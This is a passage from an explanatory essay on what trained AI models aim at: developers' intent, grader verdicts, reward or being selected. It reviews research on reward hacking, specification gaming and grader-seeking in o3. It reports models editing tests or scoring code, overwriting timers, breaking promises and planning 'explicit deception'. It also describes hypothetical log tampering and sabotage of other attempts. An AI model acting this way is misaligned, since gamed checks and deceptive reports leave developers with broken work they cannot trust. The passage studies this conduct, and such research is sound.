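"What the developers meant" could refer to several people's wishes. A user might want the tests to pass by this evening, the company might want code that works, and the engineer who wrote the tests might not have thought about either. Training combines all this into one score. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that some earlier discussions imagined an AI that would do whatever was in its developers' best long-term interest, while current efforts mostly aim for models that follow the instructions they get in each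 context. The first kind of model, unlike the second, could override an instruction it thought unwise.

Developers' wishes also change, and an agent that treats reward as evidence of something fixed is slow to adapt. Suppose the agent from the earlier example receives repeated scores for the same kind of revision. The first score gets a weight of 1/2 in its estimate, the next gets 1/3, and the hundredth gets 1/101. If the developers then change their minds, the agent will treat the new score as an error and barely adjust.

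An agent that expects the developers' wishes to change will keep paying attention to them, but it still has to serve the wishes they hold at some particular time. If it aims to satisfy whatever they want next year, it has a reason to steer them toward wanting things that are easy to provide, and if it aims at what they want now, it has a reason to resist later corrections. The choice matters in practice for inoculation prompting, because developers who use it ask for cheating during training and need the model to stop when they stop asking. A model that took their wishes during training as final would go on cheating.

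## The view that trained models do not aim at the loss at all

The four candidates all rest on the assumption that a trained model aims at something connected with its score. The alignment researcher Alex Turner disputed this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He thought the word "reward" misled people because it suggests something an agent enjoys and wants. In common training methods, reward is a number used to strengthen or weaken whatever the network just did, so Turner suggested calling it a "cognition-updater".

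### Strengthening what was already there

In basic policy-gradient methods, the reward enters the update in one place:

change in weights = η × (reward − average reward) × direction that makes the action more likely

The reward affects the size of each training step and whether it goes forward or backward along a direction that depends on what the network was computing when it acted. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the network is presumably processing trash and cans, so pressing the button strengthens those computations. It can strengthen computations about the button itself only if the network is performing them and they help to steer the action.

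If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself. But its training has made it choose actions that put trash away, and pressing the button doesn't do that. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since it can foresee that pressing it would make it a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for a similar reason.

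One objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce models that aim for it. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects as much as it favors getting reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people have that as their main aim. These examples show that selecting for reward doesn't guarantee a model that seeks it. They are less convincing when doing the task and getting the most reward require different actions during training, as with Cotra's biased raters, because a model that aims only at the task then loses reward.

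Textbook theorems guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the reward-maximizing policy, but they typically require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. Turner pointed out that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

### Planning, and models that have read about reward

Turner limited his claim to policy-gradient methods without planning, and accepted that AIXI would maximize reward. His critics consider this a large exception. An agent that predicts each plan's reward and picks the best plan does optimize reward, and Everitt and colleagues' standard agent works this way. The game-playing program AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of a game, and programs of this kind will give up pieces or territory to make a win more certain, even though capturing pieces usually helps. Turner answered that AlphaZero's search relies on a learned estimate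 of how good each position is, and that this estimate might track something that merely accompanied winning. The critics replied that a longer search corrects such errors.

The critics are right that planning can make reward the target, but planning doesn't determine what "reward" refers to. A planning agent optimizes whatever its own model represents as reward. AlphaZero, like Cohen's chess program, aims at winning positions and not at a stored number.

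It is less clear whether this view applies to language models. Developers often train them with policy gradients, but the models can reason about consequences in writing before they act, and they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In 2022, Turner assumed that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, when the system knew nothing about reward. He withdrew that argument in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (Turner, 2025). A pretrained model may already have thoughts about reward, which training can then strengthen. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found such thoughts in o3. Its reasoning about grading and oversight increased during training, in capability tests and games as well as in alignment tests.

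Turner also worries that models learn from their training text that smart AIs chase reward, and might then chase it themselves. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce what he calls a reward optimizer, a model that reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can't have both. His prediction would fail only if a model trained this way made that choice more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

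### What the cheating shows

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the behavior that both sides try to explain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave several of them programming and AI research tasks. Some models raised their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, or by finding stored answers. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, perhaps because it could see the whole scoring function there.

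The models generally understood that users didn't want this. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Instructions didn't help much either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces figures showing that o3 planned to cheat on one task in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended. METR made only 20 attempts with each prompt, so the increase of three attempts could be chance. People who tried METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who cheated in this way.

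This is good evidence that the models were not aiming at the developers' intent on those tasks, but weaker evidence that they were aiming at reward. METR points out that the models received no reward in these tests, so their behavior can only reflect what earlier training had taught them. On one task, models often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. A habit carried over from training would explain this well, although a reward-seeking model with a mistaken belief might do the same.

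Turner argues that "reward hacking" has two meanings. One is reward optimization, in which a model tries to raise the numerical reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function. The other is specification gaming, in which it finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as hard-coding the answers to tests. He thinks nearly all the reward hacking observed so far is specification gaming. As evidence against reward optimization, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude toward modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

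Turner's distinction is hard to apply to models that alter the scoring code. In the comments on Turner's later essay, one reader mentioned an AI that was told to make a function run quickly and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another reader classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, so didn't think the AI had targeted the reward itself. That seems reasonable, but it means a model can take control of a measurement without caring about the number that training computes from it. Such a model would still be wireheading by the definition used here.

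A model's written reasoning may not show what it is aiming at. Turner lists four ways to read a model's statement that "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase that AIs use in its training text, treating reward as a means to something else, or aiming at reward for its own sake.

Others think a weaker kind of reward-seeking is already present. One commenter suggested that o3 really does "want" to "solve the task", where solving it means something closer to what training rewards than to what people intend, and that it will try new tricks to do so. On this account, o3 still wouldn't seize control of its reward if it could. Højmark and colleagues point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that a model can cheat out of habit, without any interest in reward, and that a model that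 thinks carefully about its grader might never cheat.

### When would training favor reward-seeking?

If a model can already think about reward, much depends on whether those thoughts help it score. Meinke's *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this with a deliberately simple mathematical model. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. Let p be the share of attempts that do, S their average reward, and L the average reward of the other attempts, which rely on skills specific to the task. Then

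expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

Training can change p, S and L. Meinke makes each one a sigmoid function of an underlying quantity, which keeps it between 0 and 1. If training follows the slope of the expected reward and all three learn equally easily, the pushes on the quantities behind p and L are

push on p = p(1 − p)(S − L)

push on L = (1 − p) × L(1 − L)

Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, and earns an average of 0.8 when it does and 0.5 when it doesn't. Training pushes it to reason about reward more often with a strength of about 0.003, and to do better without that reasoning with a strength of about 0.25, which is 83 times as strong. The model will probably become good at the task without reasoning about reward, and once it earns as much that way, reward-seeking no longer has an advantage.

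Varied training can reverse this. Suppose a tendency to reason about reward carries over fully from each task to all the others, while task-specific skills don't carry over at all. With 83 such tasks, training would initially push about equally toward reasoning about reward and toward task-specific skills. If the model initially reasoned about reward in only 0.1% of attempts, reaching that balance would take about 830 tasks. Meinke finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it prevails, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Simulations in which the tasks differed from one another gave a similar pattern, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and carried over at least as well as the other skills.

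The result depends mostly on those two conditions, and Meinke proposes testing them in small language-model experiments. He also assumes that learning a task-specific skill doesn't help a model when it seeks reward on the same task. He calls this assumption unrealistic and expects that dropping it would make reward-seeking more likely.

A commenter objected that the model leaves out the resources that skills require. If reward-seeking could replace many separate skills, training might favor it no matter how rare it was at first. But if it works only on top of those skills, it requires additional resources, and training should improve the skills instead. The same commenter noted that carrying over between tasks can't define reward-seeking, because arithmetic skills also carry over.

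Another commenter imagined a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant might seize control of its reward signal, or it might make elaborate plans to force the user to exercise without ever considering changing the reward. The commenter asked whether Meinke wanted to separate assistants that seize the signal from those that don't. Meinke answered that he was only trying to separate models that think about the grading process from models that simply act in ways that score well. The commenter objected that this conflated whether a model plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can change. Meinke's result therefore concerns when models will reason about reward, and does not establish what they will take reward to be.

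*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also describes a case where the starting point matters. In its toy model, reinforcement learning can entrench whichever strategies the trained model happens to try first, even if a different kind of reasoning would earn the same reward.

### Many local motives

A model could have real motives without a single aim that unites them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* uses the word "kludge" for a collection of motives that training has tuned to whatever led to reward, such as hard-coding test cases or flattering the user. In training, a model with these motives can behave just like a reward-seeker. If a new way to get reward appeared, a competent reward-seeker would look for it and use it, but a kludge probably wouldn't pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training.

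In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026) distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" by how they respond to new evidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has verbal habits that probably pleased an AI judge in training. A user can convince it that these habits are annoying, and it can explain why, but it keeps using them. A model trying to please either the user or a judge of the user's satisfaction should stop.

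Sometimes models do adapt. Nostalgebraist suggests that they pursue reward flexibly when a situation looks graded and behave differently when it doesn't. According to him, METR couldn't give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score on one set of tests because it cheated so much, yet he uses the same model for programming almost every day and can't recall it cheating. In his own informal comparisons, models that received a score from a judge fixated on raising it. When he gave them the judge's criteria as a description of what he wanted, without a score, they came closer to what he had in mind.

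These are one person's observations, and some readers reported seeing cheating regularly in ordinary programming work. One reader suspected that the important difference is between short exchanges with frequent human feedback and long runs without it, since graded tasks are usually long runs. Another doubted that reflexes and reward-pursuit are separate, because more varied training could make reflexes steadily more sophisticated. Still, a mixture of motives can explain both the persistent verbal habits and the inventive cheating, which are hard to explain together with any single fixed aim.

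Such a mixture may not last. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that reflection could change a model's motives, perhaps more than training does. Models that remember more and communicate with one another might also develop new motives after deployment.

### From referents to cues

If a model is a mixture, "the loss" may have no single meaning for it, but we can still ask which cue controls its behavior in each context.

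| What the model sees | Motive this sets off | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A user's plain question | Give the correct product | 408 |
| The heading of the publisher with the faulty answer key | Continue as that publisher's book would | 418 |
| A test file that expects 418 | Pass the visible test | 418 |

An observer who saw only one row could conclude that the model aims at the developers' intent, at the data-generating process or at the grader's verdict. None of these conclusions would reliably predict the other rows. They also wouldn't predict what the model does when two cues appear together, such as when a user pastes the sum with the publisher's heading and explains that the answer will go on an invoice. If training rarely combined those cues, it may have done little to determine which one the model follows.

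A model without a general aim can still be unsafe. For example, a habit of editing tests can do damage even if the model isn't aiming for a high score. But separate habits are less likely to combine into a long plan for taking control of the grading, because they don't serve a common goal.

A sign of grading can be one of the cues. Højmark and colleagues' measurements suggest that o3 became more responsive to its grader's supposed preferences as training went on. When such a cue controls the model's behavior, the model is a reward-seeker for as long as the cue lasts, and its behavior again depends on what it takes the grade to be.

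## Which candidates training can tell apart, and which are easiest to learn

Training can determine what a model takes its grade to be only when the candidates lead to different scores. If several score equally well, which one the model ends up aiming at depends on other factors, such as how easily the network can learn each one and which it learned first.

### From an action to a changed model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen starts from the principle that a tendency in a model gains influence when the behavior it produces causes training to strengthen it. "Influence" here means only how much the tendency affects what the model does. To work out which aims will gain influence, Mallen uses a diagram of causes and effects, based on one that Buck Shlegeris drew. The example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a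 score from a reward model:

action → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence on the deployed model

Each aim has a place on or beside this chain. If a model is good at achieving its aim, we can ask whether doing so also brings about the last step. The coding agent has no data-generating process like the one in pretraining, which would come before the labels, where the model's outputs can't affect it.

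| What the model aims at | Place on the chain | When training strengthens the aim |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers meant | Beside it | When doing what they meant also scores well |
| The process behind the data | Before the labels | When the labels record the process faithfully |
| The labels or the grader's verdict | Just before the loss or reward | Whenever the label or verdict decides the score |
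| The number used in the update | The loss or reward itself | Whenever the model manages to improve it |
| The number in the log file | A side effect of the reward | While the model raises it by earning reward |
| The return on one action | Between reward and influence | Whenever the model manages to raise it |
| Being selected | The end of the chain | Whenever the model judges correctly what leads to selection |

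Of the candidate aims, the one the developers intend earns the least reward when the scoring is flawed. A model that wants to pass only the correct tests gets less reward than one that also passes the faulty ones and flatters the reward model. Mallen doesn't think this rules out the intended aim. A model could mostly want what its developers want and have a few bad habits that make up the missing reward. Training also stops well short of the highest possible reward. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning certain kinds of cheating because they never tried them.

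Mallen compares the calculation to updating a probability on evidence. Selection is the evidence, and how easy each aim is to learn corresponds to its starting probability. So the most likely aim isn't necessarily the one that does best in training.

### The number in the log file

An aim that lies beside the chain can gain or lose influence depending on what the model can do. Suppose a training run copies every reward into a log file, and a model wants the number in the log to be high. As long as it can't write to the log, its best option is to pass the tests. Passing them raises the reward, which raises the logged number and leads training to strengthen the aim.

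Now suppose the model finds out how to edit the log. It had been passing the tests in 60% of episodes, so its average reward is 0.6. In one episode, it hands in an empty program and writes a 1 in the log. The update uses the real reward of 0, which is 0.6 below average, so training weakens whatever led to the edit. If the model had done its work as usual and edited the log afterwards, training would, on average, have neither strengthened nor weakened the editing. But a model that aims only at a high number in the log has no reason to keep working once it can write the number itself.

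So training with the same rewards can reinforce an aim in a weak model and remove it from a more capable one. An aim that is merely correlated with reward survives training only if the correlation holds once the model starts acting on the aim.

In a footnote, Mallen mentions a stranger example. A model might come to want a pattern of activity inside its own network that had accompanied success in training, much as people want to feel happy. It would usually behave like a reward-seeker, but would produce the pattern directly instead if it could. This would be a kind of wireheading that doesn't involve tampering with the developers' training score.

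### Wanting the return, or wanting to be selected

Some aims come later in the chain than reward. For example, Redwood Research describes a model that wants a high return on each action. Such a model can behave differently from an ordinary reward-seeker when rewards arrive at several points in an episode.

Suppose the discount γ is 0.9, and a model can take a reward of 1 immediately or wait three steps for a reward of 1.2. A model that wants the highest total reward for the episode will wait. But the later reward adds only 0.9³ × 1.2 ≈ 0.87 to the discounted return, so training strengthens taking the immediate reward more than it strengthens waiting, which favors a model that wants the highest discounted return.

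Details of the algorithm can also favor other aims. Some methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If four attempts each earn 0.6, none is reinforced. If one attempt could reduce the other three to zero, the average would fall to 0.15 and that attempt would be 0.45 above it. Training would then reinforce sabotage, even though the saboteur's own reward was still 0.6.

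Many methods also limit how far a single update can change the probability of an action, typically to about 20%. Beyond that limit, a higher return doesn't strengthen the action any further, so a model that took big risks for very large returns would lose influence to one that aimed at being strengthened. Redwood Research notes that training might just as well produce a model that pursues return but gives less weight to each additional unit.

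Being selected is the last step in the chain, and it depends on more than reward because developers test their models before releasing them. They could make a model a real offer of high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward would accept and reveal its motive, while a model that wants to influence the deployed system would decline. Tests like this select against reward-seekers in a way that ordinary training doesn't. The remaining model might be well-meaning, or it might want to be selected and be able to look well-meaning.

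### How hard training pushes

How strongly training favors one aim over another depends on how often they lead to different outputs and how much the difference costs. Roughly,

pressure = share of cases where the aims differ × average loss gap in those cases

In the 17 × 24 example, the model that gives the intended answer and the model that matches the process assign different probabilities on every item. Their average losses were 0.277 and 0.168 nats, so training favors matching the process by about 0.11 nats per item. A model aiming at the labels and a model aiming at the process make different predictions only in the variant where a script changed every 418 to 419 under the publisher's heading. If a model aiming at the publisher's output gives 419 a probability of only 1% there, its loss is 4.6 nats on each of those items, while a model aiming at the labels has almost no loss.

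| Aims compared | Share of items where they differ | Average gap there (nats) | Pressure (nats per item) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process or intent | 100% | 0.11 | 0.11, toward the process |
| Labels or process, with labels unaltered | 0% | None | 0 |
| Labels or process, with the script | 4% | 4.6 | 0.18, toward the labels |
| Computed number or labels, with no way to edit the number | 0% | None | 0 |

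The last pressure is zero if the model never has an opportunity to edit its loss during training, however much it would gain by doing so. A model that would overwrite the number at the first opportunity then gets the same updates as one that never would. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to take the opportunity, because updates depend only on what it tries. Suppose one episode in 100,000 lets the model raise its reward from 0.5 to 1 by editing it. Making the edit whenever possible would raise the average reward by 0.000005 per episode, and even that difference has no effect on training until the model makes the edit in some attempt.

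Strong pressure on one question doesn't necessarily change a model's general aim either. If a pretraining dataset has 10 trillion tokens, 10,000 copies of the question make up about a billionth of it, so the 0.11 nats average out to about 0.0000000001 per token. Gradient descent will still correct the model's answer to 17 × 24, but it can do so by adding an exception for this question. Training favors changing the general aim only if similar disagreements turn up in many different places, so that one rule does better than a long list of exceptions.

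### How often the aims must come apart

The rule gives the size of the push but doesn't show how much is enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about this for reinforcement learning. Total reward in each episode is scaled from 0 to 1, so pursuing the wrong goal can lower it by at most 1. If the wrong goal fails only in a share α of the training situations, its average shortfall is at most α. Real training ends with a model whose score is close to the best possible, say within ε. When α is no larger than ε, a model that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still pass as fully trained.

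The theorem shows only that the wrong goal can survive. To find out when it does, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained simulated mice to find cheese in mazes. In one set of mazes, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mice tended to head for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, unless about 10% of the training mazes had also put it elsewhere. In another set, the cheese was usually on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of the training mazes was enough. In earlier work on a modified version of the video game CoinRun, 2% was enough, though nobody tried a smaller share. So the share of such examples that training needs can differ tenfold between tasks that look very similar.

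Developers can make the unusual cases more frequent in training by looking for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used training methods that keep returning to the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner task, these methods worked even when only 1% of mazes had the cheese away from the corner. When such mazes never occurred, the methods helped only if they could edit existing mazes into new ones that separated the goals.

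This approach assumes that the reward is right in the unusual cases. For a language model with a fallible grader, those may be the cases where the reward is wrong. Repeating those cases in training would then push the model harder toward the grader's verdict and away from what the developers intended.

### When two aims earn the same

Zero pressure doesn't mean that both aims survive in equal measure. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a model that approaches a task in one of several ways, each with some probability. Every approach has an underlying score that determines its probability, and training changes the score by

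push = probability of the approach × (its reward − average reward)

When two approaches earn the same reward, training reinforces the more common one more strongly, so its lead grows until it dominates.

For example, suppose a model thinks about what the user wants in 8% of its attempts and about what the grader wants in 2%. Both kinds of attempt succeed and earn 1, while the other 90% fail and earn 0. By the time training has reduced failures to about 5%, the model thinks about the user in more than 92% of attempts and about the grader in about 2.4%. The ratio between them has risen from 4:1 to almost 39:1, even though both earned the same reward throughout. If the starting shares had been swapped, thinking about the grader would have become dominant by the same ratio, and the scores would have been identical.

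With enough training, a difference in reward can overturn such a lead. In another version, honest work gets an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, and cheating always gets 1. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the model learns honest work first, then switches to cheating with further training. In this toy model, the approach with the highest reward always wins eventually, but real training may stop long before that.

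With small batches of attempts, chance also matters. An approach that happens to come up a few more times in the first batches can gain a lasting lead, so two runs from the same starting model can end with different aims. These results come from one simple formula with three options, and they may not carry over to language models. If they do, the aim a model ends with depends heavily on what gives an aim its initial share.

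### The shortest description

The easiest aims to learn may be the simplest, since networks tend to learn simple things first. Hubinger and colleagues measure an aim's simplicity by how much information it takes to describe the aim, given a good model of the world. Any model that predicts text well needs information about people, websites and computers, whatever its aim, so only the extra information needed to specify the aim counts.

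By this measure, minimizing cross-entropy loss adds almost no length to a predictor's description. But a predictor also needs a camera, and some cameras take longer to describe than others. Hubinger and colleagues think the general inductor probably has the simplest one, because it needs no rule for excluding any source of data. A predictor with a fixed, physical camera needs additional information to exclude simulated sources. They suggest that developers collect data as simply as possible, so that the safe, physical camera is easier to describe.

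A model that aims to satisfy human preferences has to store far less information if it stores only a pointer, an instruction to look the preferences up in its knowledge of people, than if it stores the preferences themselves. Hubinger and colleagues think even the pointer might need many bits, because it has to specify where human preferences are in a detailed picture of the world. They therefore rank aims close to prediction above the developers' intent.

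Carlsmith doubts that the differences are large. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts about as complex as honesty, and has learned at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model's capacity. A capable model will use those parameters anyway, since it needs to understand honesty, helpfulness and reward whether or not it aims at them.

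The remaining factor is how hard it is to turn a concept the model already has into an aim. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi is harder to explain, but it isn't obviously harder to pursue for someone who understands both. If a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, it could identify each one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, pointing to any concept would take at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the one that needs the fewest.

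Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why simplicity matters. If simple aims do better because they leave more parameters free for other work, 50 parameters out of a trillion make no noticeable difference. But if training favors simple solutions in their own right, and each extra bit halves the chance of finding one, 50 bits make an aim about a million billion times less likely. Carlsmith finds the first reason more convincing. He also points out that training selects strongly. Even if each step of gradient descent only halved the remaining possibilities, 50 steps would make up the difference, provided that the aims lead to different scores.

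A strong preference for simplicity would also have odd consequences. If "maximize hydrogen" were the shortest goal a model could express, we would have to expect models to pursue it, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Training might avoid this problem by making the concepts it uses easier for a model to specify. But training involves reward, the grader and the assigned task, so all three should become easier to specify, and simplicity would no longer rank them clearly.

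The shortest aim may not distinguish between the candidates. "Get a good score" covers the grader's verdict, the reward used in the update and the number in the log. Singling out one of these takes extra information, and a model gains nothing by storing it as long as all three agree in training. A model with this aim might not be aiming at any one of them in particular until it met a situation in which they differed.

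The same uncertainty applies to Cohen's assumption that an agent has no strong built-in bias against the theory that reward comes from the recorded number. The description-length estimates give little reason to expect such a bias in a model that already knows about computers, but they don't rule out a bias from other aspects of how the model learns.

### What is prominent in training

A concept could also be easier to learn because training has already made it prominent, as Mallen suggests for the intended aim. The idea of satisfying a judge may have a similar advantage, because ordinary text contains many exams, reviews and performance targets, as well as requests for help. "Reward" in the technical sense appears mostly in writing about machine learning, though reinforcement learning can make a model more familiar with it.

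Which of these candidates is most prominent depends on whether the concept is active when the model is choosing its output, and whether training then rewards acting on it. Word counts wouldn't settle this. Novels mention murder far more often than they mention software tests, but that doesn't give a coding assistant the goal of murder.

Some small-scale evidence suggests that earlier exposure does matter, at least for things that are hard to learn. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment in which small models were pretrained on correct and misaligned variants of several artificial tasks, then trained on the correct variants. Later training on the misaligned variant of one task in a narrow setting also changed the models' behavior in other settings. For a hard task, the change in other settings relative to the change in the trained setting rose from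 about 0.20 to 0.37 as the misaligned variant's share of pretraining increased. For an easy task, it stayed at around 0.3. By analogy, reading a lot about reward-seeking AIs might make little difference to whether a model becomes reward-seeking, if that motive is easy to learn anyway.

Prominence also depends on the kind of network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then let them choose between two other objects. An agent trained on red crosses earns the same reward whether it wants red things, crosses or only red crosses. Shape generally influenced choices more than color did, and the cross was the most influential feature and black the least. Nothing in the reward favored shape, so the preference came from how these networks process images. No comparable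 measurement exists for "grader" and "what the user wants" in a language model.

### Which concept comes first

A model can't aim at something it has no concept of. Carlsmith argues that early in training, before a model knows that it is in training, it may have no concept of the reward process. It can already have concepts of honesty, its task and people's approval. An aim that forms at this stage is therefore more likely to involve one of these, and it may be easier for later training to adjust that aim than to replace it. For example, a model that was trained to collect gold coins but has come to want round gold things needs only a small change to want gold coins.

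This favors the developers' intent as the model's target if the model's early idea of helpfulness is roughly right, but it can also favor the grader's verdict. Carlsmith thinks models trained on human feedback may first come to want something like human approval. Once such a model learns about raters and reward models, wanting their approval in particular is also a small step.

Brown and Young found that early goals persist. They trained 12 agents on one object and 96 on two objects in succession. After the second stage, agents still placed some value on the first object's features, even those the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

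If language models behave similarly, a model that already wants to help users might attribute its later successes to helpfulness and learn less about graders. An early interest in graders could block helpfulness in the same way. The comparison is limited because the maze agents started with no knowledge, while a language model usually has the concept of a grader before reinforcement learning begins. It may still have to learn that the concept applies to its own situation.

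Early aims can also shape what the model tries later. Mallen describes a model that gets caught cheating a few times early in training and learns not to cheat. It then never discovers a subtler way to cheat that would have earned more reward, so the pressure toward cheating never takes effect. Mallen accepts that if training often works like this, his diagram won't be much use for predicting models' aims.

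On the other hand, an early aim may not survive if the model spends a long time serving a different one. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away. After every brick, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make him better at stacking. Carlsmith suspects the altruist would end up loving well-stacked bricks, and perhaps no longer caring about what the money was for. A model that earned reward only as a means to something else might likewise end up wanting the reward itself, or just wanting tests to pass. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 grew more responsive to the grader, which suggests that whatever aims the model started with did not keep its behavior from changing.

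## Experiments in which the candidates conflict

To find out what a model aims at, researchers need situations in which the candidates call for different actions. Burns and colleagues created one by training strong models on a weaker model's mistakes, but a strong model can learn to copy a mistake without any information about where it came from. A clearer test uses a model that has information about what each party wants and must choose between them.

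The simplest experiment is to state the conflict in the prompt, but capable models may recognize this as a test. Højmark and colleagues give hand-picked examples. One model thought a stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Another sided with users because it thought graders would reward this, though its choice alone would have made it look loyal to users.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

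Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed before they tested it. They trained it on invented articles, memos and textbooks that presented a false claim as true, until the model treated the claim as background knowledge. The claims were about Python style: whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension", whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch errors or stop when one occurs. None of these questions has a right answer, so the model had no reason of its own to expect a grader to prefer one side.

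In early trials the researchers taught the model about one authority at a time, which didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aims to please users could learn that graders reward comprehensions, infer that users like them too, and look like a reward-seeker.

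The final method gives the model two authorities with opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as

grader gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − rate(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

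where "rate" is how often the copy with those beliefs writes comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. One that simply liked comprehensions would use them equally often in both copies, and its gap would be zero.

The experiments pitted the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership, and an imaginary EU regulation. The leadership stood in for the developers, and the regulation served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it while programming. For each authority and preference, the researchers generated about 4,600 documents. These described what the authority wanted but never how AI models responded, since a model might otherwise imitate the behavior it had read about.

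Højmark and colleagues also measure the gap in log-odds so that they can average styles that start from different rates. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between how often a feature appears and how often it doesn't. A rise from 50% to 59% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both nine percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and the second by 11.

### What changed during o3's training

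They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3 on capabilities, without safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 separate models, one for every combination of six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions. All the models then took 14 programming tests.

Averaged over the tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew against every opponent between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and the regulation against one another. So the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just more obedient to any authority it read about.

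The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a test involving a promise. It was smaller and sometimes uncertain on programming exercises in a realistic environment and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the model may have recalled the documents less often on those tasks. They also checked whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or had more chances to recall them because they reasoned for longer. Neither explanation adequately accounted for the trend. But all the evidence for the trend comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short.

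### Keeping a promise

A model's choice of quotation marks matters little, so the researchers repeated the experiment using honesty instead. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the leadership demands honesty. The other set taught that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership demands finishing the task by any means.

In the main test, the model needs administrator rights to finish a programming task. A supervisor grants them only if the model promises never to use a certain file-editing tool, and the task is impossible without that tool. The model can keep its promise and report that it failed, or break the promise and finish the task.

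| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion and leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty and leadership wanted completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late checkpoint kept its promises even though it believed the leadership wanted it to break them, so the 9% rate of broken promises is less reassuring than it looks. Before it read any documents, the checkpoint broke the promise at a rate close to 87%, so most of the gap comes from the documents that told it the grader rewards honesty.

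The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent to the model by discussing it so much. Both copies share that effect, so comparing them largely removes it. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

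In one published example, the late checkpoint recalls the leadership's policy and considers whether the scenario is testing for honesty. It decides that the unit tests would fail if it kept its word, and plans what it calls "explicit deception". In another example, about quotation marks, it recalls only the grader's preference. Cases like this can't show whether the model favors the grader over the leadership, because it could be assuming that everyone wants what the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues chose both examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often the model recalls only one authority's preference.

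### Checking the measurement

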